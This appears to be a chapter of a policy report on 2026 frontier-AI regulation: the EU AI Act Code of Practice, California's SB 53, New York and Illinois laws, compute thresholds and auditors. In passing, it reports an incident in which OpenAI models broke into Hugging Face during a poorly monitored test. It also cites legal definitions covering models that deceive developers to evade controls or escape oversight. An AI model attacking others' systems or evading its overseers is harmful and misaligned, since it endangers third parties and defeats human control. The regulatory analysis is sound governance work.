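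Because the delay comes before pretraining, it leaves time to change decisions that would already be fixed by the time of a review before RL. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable, a policy it calls an experiment. Staff can use those two weeks to look for faults before the model helps build its successors. By comparison, OpenAI took about eight weeks to act on its first warning, from the team's observation in late May to the alarm of 19 July.

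The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A small effect is plausible, because other research continues at Anthropic and elsewhere. But Anthropic mainly wanted time for security work, and the estimate does not measure the benefit of that. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft or an escape even if the delay did not postpone dangerous capabilities at all.

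But these steps slow AI development much less than Westover thinks necessary, as he writes on the AI Futures Project's own blog. One of the stopgap laws he suggests would bar companies from using any model for AI research until it is six months old, a wait about 13 times as long as Anthropic's.

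## California and the European Union: risk assessment required by law

OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves when to pause in 2026 and when to resume. By then, two laws required the largest developers to assess their models' risks. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, since August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The EU sets a procedure for assessing risk, while California mainly requires each large developer to publish and follow its own.

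### The European procedure

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that the models' abilities could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below this threshold as having systemic risk.

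Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act itself says little about how. The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to, but a developer that does not sign has to show in some other way that it obeys the Act. A signatory promises to take these steps:

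1. It writes a safety framework that describes its methods and the level of risk it will accept.
2. It identifies the risks. Every signatory must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation of people, and must look for others.
3. It tests the model, works out how each harm could come about, and estimates its likelihood and severity. It may give the estimate as a number or as a word such as "moderate".
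4. It compares the result with the criteria in its framework, which usually describe levels of capability, and leaves a margin for error.
5. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again, or it does not release the model.
6. It records all this in a report, and watches for problems after release.

Engineers follow nearly the same steps for a pressure vessel. But under the Code, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable and does not have to give numbers, so Anthropic could describe a risk as "low" in a European report too.

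The developer sends its documents to the AI Office, a part of the Commission.

| What the developer must send | When |
|---|---|
| Notice that a model has crossed the computing line | Within two weeks of crossing it, or of learning that it will |
| Safety framework | Within five working days of approving it, which must happen at least two weeks before release |
| Report on the model and its risks | By release, or up to 15 working days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report |
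| Updated report on its most capable models | Usually at least every six months |
| First report of a serious incident | Within 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code also requires a developer to assign four roles within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and checking that it is sound. The people in those roles must have enough money, staff, information and computing power. Clear roles might have helped OpenAI act sooner on its first warning in May 2026.

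### European enforcement

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also demand documents and order a company to correct problems, according to the Chinese business journalist 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints from the public, businesses that build on the models, and whistleblowers.

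OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The EU's AI Office has few people to enforce the AI Act. Its model evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about a quarter of the number of engineers Anthropic moved to safety and reliability work that autumn. On 24 August the office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler describes them as less simple than that suggests (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about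 safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). After four months of questions, it is too early to tell whether the Commission would block a model that a developer had judged safe.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, assess whether a model has reached them, choose safeguards, use outside assessors and protect the model's weights. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

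The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such incidents include a model helping with weapons, carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of these risks and say how far outsiders took part. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

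A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The highest European fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million.

Companies may not punish employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must provide an anonymous channel for reports. But this protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who sees a model escape may have to rely on other laws.

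### The first year in California

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues), a review of SB 53. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, while giving government the means to check what they report. The resulting evidence should help legislators write better rules later. But ten months after the law took effect, basic questions were still open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The review also says California must ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Some contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in these questions. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works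 at Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, a single document explaining how its practices fit both SB 53 and the European Code. The company continued to base its decisions on its Preparedness Framework. The new document covers the four risks in the Code, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so European law seems to have widened the range of risks the company says it assesses.

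The July attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in the Californian law. The state said that the incident did not meet the threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The reason seems to be the law's definition of a critical incident, which includes theft of weights and loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed, and nobody was. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The European Code's threshold is lower, because a serious security breach counts even if nobody is hurt.

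California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, still sued OpenAI in November over the attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he blames a lack of safeguards. No court has yet tested these allegations, but the suit shows that a developer may have to defend itself in court over an incident it did not have to report.

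OpenAI had itself asked legislators in August to strengthen SB 53 by amending it to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the state should have kept his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down.

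### New York and Illinois

Two other states have followed California. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and, from 2028, will require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit, which no other state yet requires.

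### Research and models that never go on sale

The AI Act does not apply to models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. These exemptions are meant to protect the freedom of science and to spare laboratories from having to seek compliance advice before each experiment.

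The exemption poses little risk for most university work, since a student who trains a small image classifier is unlikely to hurt anyone. But it depends on the purpose of the work, not on how dangerous it is. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, for instance, could truthfully have described its search for toxic molecules as research.

The exemption is harder to apply to the largest developers. Under the Code, a company that trains a model for sale should assess the risks during development too. No court has decided whether the Act covered the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could argue that it did not. The Commission could reply that the test became a real-world test once the models reached other people's systems, or that some of the models involved were already on sale.

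SB 53 has no general exemption for research. A model above the computing threshold is a frontier model whether or not it is for sale, and a large developer's framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. California's law therefore covers more of the work inside laboratories than the EU's does, but requires less of developers for that work.

### The computing thresholds

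Legislators chose computing as a threshold because developers can estimate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments.

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and learned from about 300 billion fragments of text, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, a thirtieth of the European threshold. A model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion fragments would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is six times the European threshold but 60 per cent of California's.

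Many leading models may fall into this gap. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which SB 53 also counts.

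A Claude model below SB 53's compute threshold is not a "frontier model," so the law does not require Anthropic to publish a risk assessment when releasing it. If Anthropic lost control of such a model and someone were hurt, the event would not be a "critical safety incident," because that definition covers only frontier models.

California's law may still cover Anthropic, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains or starts to train a single model above the threshold, and Kaplan's statement was only about "most" of Anthropic's models. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong post, thinks that the larger Mythos and Fable models probably exceeded the threshold. If he is right, Anthropic must still publish a framework, follow it and protect whistleblowers. The European duties may also cover many of the smaller models, though some could be below even 10²⁵, since Anthropic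 said that many had used "considerably less" than 10²⁶. Anthropic also tests and reports on the smaller models under its own policy, but it can change that policy.

A fixed threshold also covers fewer models of a given ability as training methods improve. If developers needed only a third as much computing each year to reach the same ability, matching a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 6.7 × 10²⁵ next year, below California's threshold, and 7.4 × 10²⁴ in three years, below Europe's. Proposed treaties that would monitor only large computing centres could have the same problem, because developers might soon be able to train dangerous models without one.

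The thresholds still cover the largest models. Our World in Data reports an estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, more than nine times California's threshold. It also reports that the computing used for notable models has grown 4.3-fold a year since 2010. But about half of the notable models in the underlying database have no computing estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, and Kaplan said that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high. Regulators therefore depend on developers to count their own operations honestly.

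The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation. In California, a state department will recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. One possible addition is a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed as a basis for shared limits. This measure would reflect better training methods as well as more computing, but it would miss abilities that a model gains through reinforcement learning.

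California's revenue threshold leaves another gap. A company with less than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report incidents and publish basic information, but it does not need a framework. This spares smaller companies the expense, but how much harm a model can do does not depend on its developer's revenue.

### Better assessments or more paperwork

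Supporters argue that these laws make assessments easier to compare and check. Previously, each company chose which risks to cover and could quietly drop one. European signatories must now cover the same four risks and follow the same steps, which is probably why manipulation appears in OpenAI's legal framework. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

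SB 53 also gives a published promise some legal force, although a company can still replace it with a weaker one. The company must publish the change and give reasons, and it breaks the law if it misleads people about whether it follows the new version. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no Californian rule sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

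The best argument for the critics who expect paperwork is that a developer can comply by describing what it already does. OpenAI published its framework about six weeks before its models attacked Hugging Face. The framework may have prevented other failures, but the attack shows that a company can publish one and still run a dangerous test without adequate monitoring. Moses adds that developers write most of the disclosures themselves, and thinks their reports consistently underestimate the risks.

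The evidence that the laws burden research is weaker. Universities rarely train models near these thresholds, the AI Act exempts pure research, and California's main duties apply only to companies with large revenues. OpenAI's request for a stronger law suggests that it does not find SB 53 very burdensome, although a large company may also welcome rules that burden its rivals more. Duplication is a more plausible burden. After one serious incident, a developer might have to meet a deadline of 72 hours in New York, 15 days in California and between 2 and 15 days in Europe, with a different definition of a reportable incident in each place. Common definitions would reduce the work without lowering the standard.

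### What outside auditors can see

People outside a company can check the assessments these laws require only if they can see the evidence. Under the European Code, independent evaluators should test models with systemic risk, but a developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. California's SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses outside evaluators but does not require it to use any.

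An outsider can see a good deal when a developer cooperates. To review the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR received a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* marks the conclusions that depend on unpublished evidence. Readers can't check these conclusions themselves, because Anthropic's argument relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring. METR saw much less for part of the August report, and Anthropic decided how much to show in both cases.

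In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic plans to widen access by having evaluators from several organisations work inside the company. They would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and would be allowed to report incidents. These evaluators could notice a test running without monitors, which nobody could learn from a finished report, but they might also come to depend on the company's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when an assumption behind them stops being true, since a model or its software can change within days.

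California has begun to regulate AI auditors before requiring any audits. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two laws the governor signed in September. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved verification organisations. Developers don't have to hire one, but if someone later sues over harm from a model, a court may take an audit into account. This gives companies a reason to seek an audit, and perhaps to choose a lenient auditor. The second law, AB 1405, sets standards of independence and requires auditors to register, but not until 2029, a year after Illinois's mandatory audits begin.

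In November the state government proposed going much further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state set minimum safety standards, that independent bodies check models during training as well as before release, and that officials be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Most of these proposals would need new legislation, which in California usually takes effect the following January. The US Department of Justice has a task force that challenges state AI laws. Until such rules pass, an auditor in California who finds a dangerous model can tell the company, and in some cases the public, but cannot stop the company from using it.
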